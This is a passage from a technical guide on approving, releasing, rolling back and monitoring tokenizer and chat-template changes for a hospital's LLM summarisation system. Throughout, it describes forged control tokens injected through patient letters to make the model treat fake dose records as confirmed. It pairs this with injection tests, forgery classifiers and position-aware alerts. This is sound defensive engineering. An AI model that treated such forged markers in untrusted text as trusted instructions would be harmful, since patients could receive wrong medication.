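| Restrict access to stored code, weights and any other model elements that need protection | High | Few people can edit the tokenizer files or the template |
| Have a qualified person who was not involved in the design review it, alongside automated checks | High | The developer who adds a token does not approve it |
| Verify acquired components before use | High | The team checks the publisher's files before editing them |
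| Provide hashes or signatures for a model and its components | Medium | The team signs its customised version |
| Archive each release with its supporting data | Low | The previous tokenizer remains available |

Read literally, the guidance can miss tokenizer changes. Booth and colleagues recommend retesting a model when developers retrain it or add new data sources, so the hospital could switch on NFKC or change a flag without retraining and meet neither condition. The tasks also do not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems, when many library upgrades happen. They include monitoring vulnerability databases for flaws in machine learning libraries, but a missing character map is unlikely to be listed there.

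The priorities also fit tokenizers imperfectly. Planning how to respond to vulnerabilities ranks high and includes deciding when to return to an earlier version, but archiving releases, which makes that return possible, ranks low.

Booth and colleagues cross-reference many tasks to version 1.1 of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a widely used list of vulnerability types published in 2023. A team that already files its findings under that list can use the cross-references to match a tokenizer fault to a NIST task, after checking the list's current edition.

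NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, advises teams to version and audit tokenizers, especially those that come from someone else's project. The advice is a few sentences in a blog post and doesn't cover who should do the auditing or what they should record.

National guidance on AI data security may also apply, and a hospital or bank may have to follow its sector's model risk rules. Its compliance staff would need to check whether those rules treat a tokenizer edit as a change to the model. If the wording is unclear, the cautious choice is to assume they do, because the edit can change the model's output as much as new weights can.

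### A scheme for approval

The scheme below combines the NIST tasks with the tests in the previous section and is not a published standard. It separates four jobs.

- **The proposer** explains why the change is worth making, lists every file and software version it affects, and identifies each place where untrusted text enters the prompt.
- **The tester** chooses the test inputs and runs them. The hospital's first developer might have tried only `@@dose`, which worked, so this should be someone else.
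- **The approver** reads the evidence and can refuse the change. This person did not work on it and isn't responsible for meeting its deadline.
- **The operator** watches the alerts after release and can return to the previous version without asking permission.

The approver, not the person who proposed the change, should sign the release with their own credentials. Booth and colleagues list multi-party authorisation, in which no one can make a change alone, among the safeguards for weights and configuration data. The server can enforce this by refusing to load files that lack the approver's signature.

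How strict the process should be depends on who writes the text and what the output can cause. The time limits in the table are examples, and each organisation would set its own.

| Exposure | Example | Approval | Longest exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write all the text | A tool that rewords internal notices | A second developer, with automated tests | 90 days |
| Outsiders write some of the text, and a person reads every output | Summaries of referral letters | An independent approver, with all tests | 30 days |
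| Outsiders write some of the text, and the output triggers actions | An agent that can change prescriptions | Approvers from security and the clinic, with repeated injection tests | 7 days, and none for a control token that outsiders can forge |

A system can move up a level when its use changes. If staff begin pasting patients' emails into the notice tool, it moves up because outsiders are writing some of its input. The hospital's letters start on the middle level, but its dose checker also reads the summaries. If the dose checker began to change orders by itself, the hospital would have to treat the system as top level.

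An exception lets a change go ahead even though it failed a requirement. Suppose the hospital requires its classifier to catch 95 of 100 forged records and the retrained classifier catches 91. The approver could allow the release for 30 days if a pharmacist reads every summary that quotes a confirmed dose. The record includes the reason, the pharmacist's task, the person responsible for improving the classifier and the expiry date. On that date, the operator restores the previous version unless the approver has signed again, because a temporary exception can easily become permanent without an automatic rollback.

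The approval record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. For the hospital it would contain:

- the purpose of the four markers and the reason for rejecting NFKC;
- the hashes of the tokenizer files, template, weights and both guards, along with the versions of Transformers and the server;
- all test inputs and results, including those of the failed first proposal;
- the names of the proposer, tester and approver, with dates;
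- any exceptions and their expiry dates;
- the version to restore if the release fails.

The results from the failed proposal are worth keeping because they show that the tests can detect a fault. Later developers can also learn from them why the tokenizer has no normaliser, which might otherwise look like an oversight.

### Releasing and rolling back the parts together

The hospital's markers work only when four parts match: the tokenizer that assigns their IDs, the template that places them, the weights that contain their trained rows, and the classifier trained to recognise forgeries. If a release replaces some of these parts but leaves an old one in place, the way the system fails depends on which part is old.

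| Old part left in place | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights | The embedding table has 32,000 rows, so IDs 32000 to 32003 cause failed lookups |
| Tokenizer | The template's markers break into ordinary pieces, just as a marker typed in a letter does |
| Chat template | Confirmed doses arrive without markers, so the model doesn't know to give them priority |
| Classifier | It catches 6 of 100 forged records instead of 91 |
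| Server's encoding settings | A marker typed into the patient's name becomes a control token |

Only the first of these is likely to stop the server. The others produce summaries that look normal.

The simplest protection is to give the whole set one identifier, stored with the hash of each part, and have the server refuse to start if any part differs. Teams often replace servers one at a time during a release, so old and new versions run side by side. Each conversation should then stay with one version. If the application stores conversations as token IDs, it has to convert them to text and encode them again before moving them to a version with a different vocabulary. Any cache of processed prompts should start empty.

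Rolling back can also bring back an old weakness. The hospital's previous set might include a vLLM version older than 0.24.0, with crash flaws that later releases fixed. Before each release, the team should therefore test the previous tokenizer and weights with the current server, so that it can restore them without bringing back those flaws. It should also mark any version withdrawn for a security fault as unavailable for rollback.

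Booth and colleagues recommend criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to a previous version and its components. They also suggest being ready to stop at any time and continue by other means. In the hospital, clinicians would read the letters themselves. An operator who has practised the switch is more likely to make it promptly.

### Logging and alerts

Booth and colleagues recommend logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs. A text-only log does not reveal forged control tokens, so the hospital should log the letter as it arrived, the exact token IDs the model received and produced, and the identifier of the version in use.

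The log also has to record which part of the prompt each ID came from. Suppose the letter occupies positions 381 to 840 of a prompt. ID 32000 at position 41 belongs to a pharmacy record that the template placed, but the same ID at position 512 is inside the letter and is a forged control token. A log without positions would show only that the marker appeared twice, which is normal for a patient with two confirmed doses.

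Four events deserve an alert, but they call for different responses.

- **A control token inside untrusted text.** The hospital's encoder cannot produce one, so even a single case means that some text has bypassed it. The server should block the request before the model receives it.
- **The spelling of a marker inside untrusted text, encoded as ordinary pieces.** The encoder has worked, but someone may be testing the system. Such text is rare in letters, so a person can look at each case. A company that builds developer tools should look for unusual increases instead.
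- **A marker in the model's reply.** The hospital's summaries should never contain one, so its appearance suggests that the model has copied or invented a record.
- **IDs that do not decode to the logged text under the approved vocabulary.** This points to a changed tokenizer file or library, and an operator should compare the running version with the approved one.

The first alert does not fire when the system is working, but it also does not fire if its own code is broken. The version 5 changes could have broken such an alert. A daily test can distinguish the two cases by running the alert code on a stored list of IDs with 32000 in the letter's positions and checking that the alert fires.

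Anyone with the vocabulary can turn logged token IDs back into text, so the log needs the same access limits and deletion dates as the letters. Storage is a smaller concern, since a 500-token letter takes about 2 kilobytes at four bytes per ID, roughly as much as its text.

### What the process costs a small team

Frequent library releases could make this process take too much staff time. With version 5, Hugging Face planned to publish minor releases every week instead of every five weeks, and its documentation has since reached version 5.14.0. At half a day per review, a team would spend 26 working days a year reviewing every weekly release, but only two if it upgraded four times a year, plus time for urgent security fixes. Keeping the library at a fixed version and upgrading on a schedule therefore takes less time and is safer, provided someone reads the security notices between upgrades.

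Most of the repeated checks can run automatically on every build. These include the file comparison, the reachability test, the check that every ID has a row, and the comparison of IDs for 10,000 archived letters, which involves only about 20 megabytes of text. The injection tests need the model, take longer and require someone to judge the results, so a small team could run them only when the markers, template or weights change.

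Independent approval is harder to automate. Two developers can approve each other's changes if neither can alter the tests without the other's agreement. A developer working alone needs someone from another department, such as the hospital's information security office. Booth and colleagues describe their tasks as a starting point rather than a checklist and expect organisations to weigh cost and feasibility, so a small team can reasonably shorten the record. It should still have a second person approve each change, because that is the main protection against mistakes the proposer can't see.

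Some customisations save too little to justify even this reduced process. Adding drug names to the vocabulary saved 160 tokens on one of the hospital's letters. At that rate, 10,000 letters a month would save 1.6 million tokens, or $12.80 at the price of $8 per million that Verma and Zhang assumed. A half-day review would cost more than a year of those savings. Domain tokens make financial sense only at a much larger volume, or when letters don't otherwise fit into the model.

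Structural markers have to be assessed differently because their benefit is accuracy, not token savings. The team can first test whether the model follows confirmed records when they appear under ordinary headings in the system message. If it does, the hospital can leave the publisher's vocabulary unchanged and review only templates, guards, data sources and upgrades.
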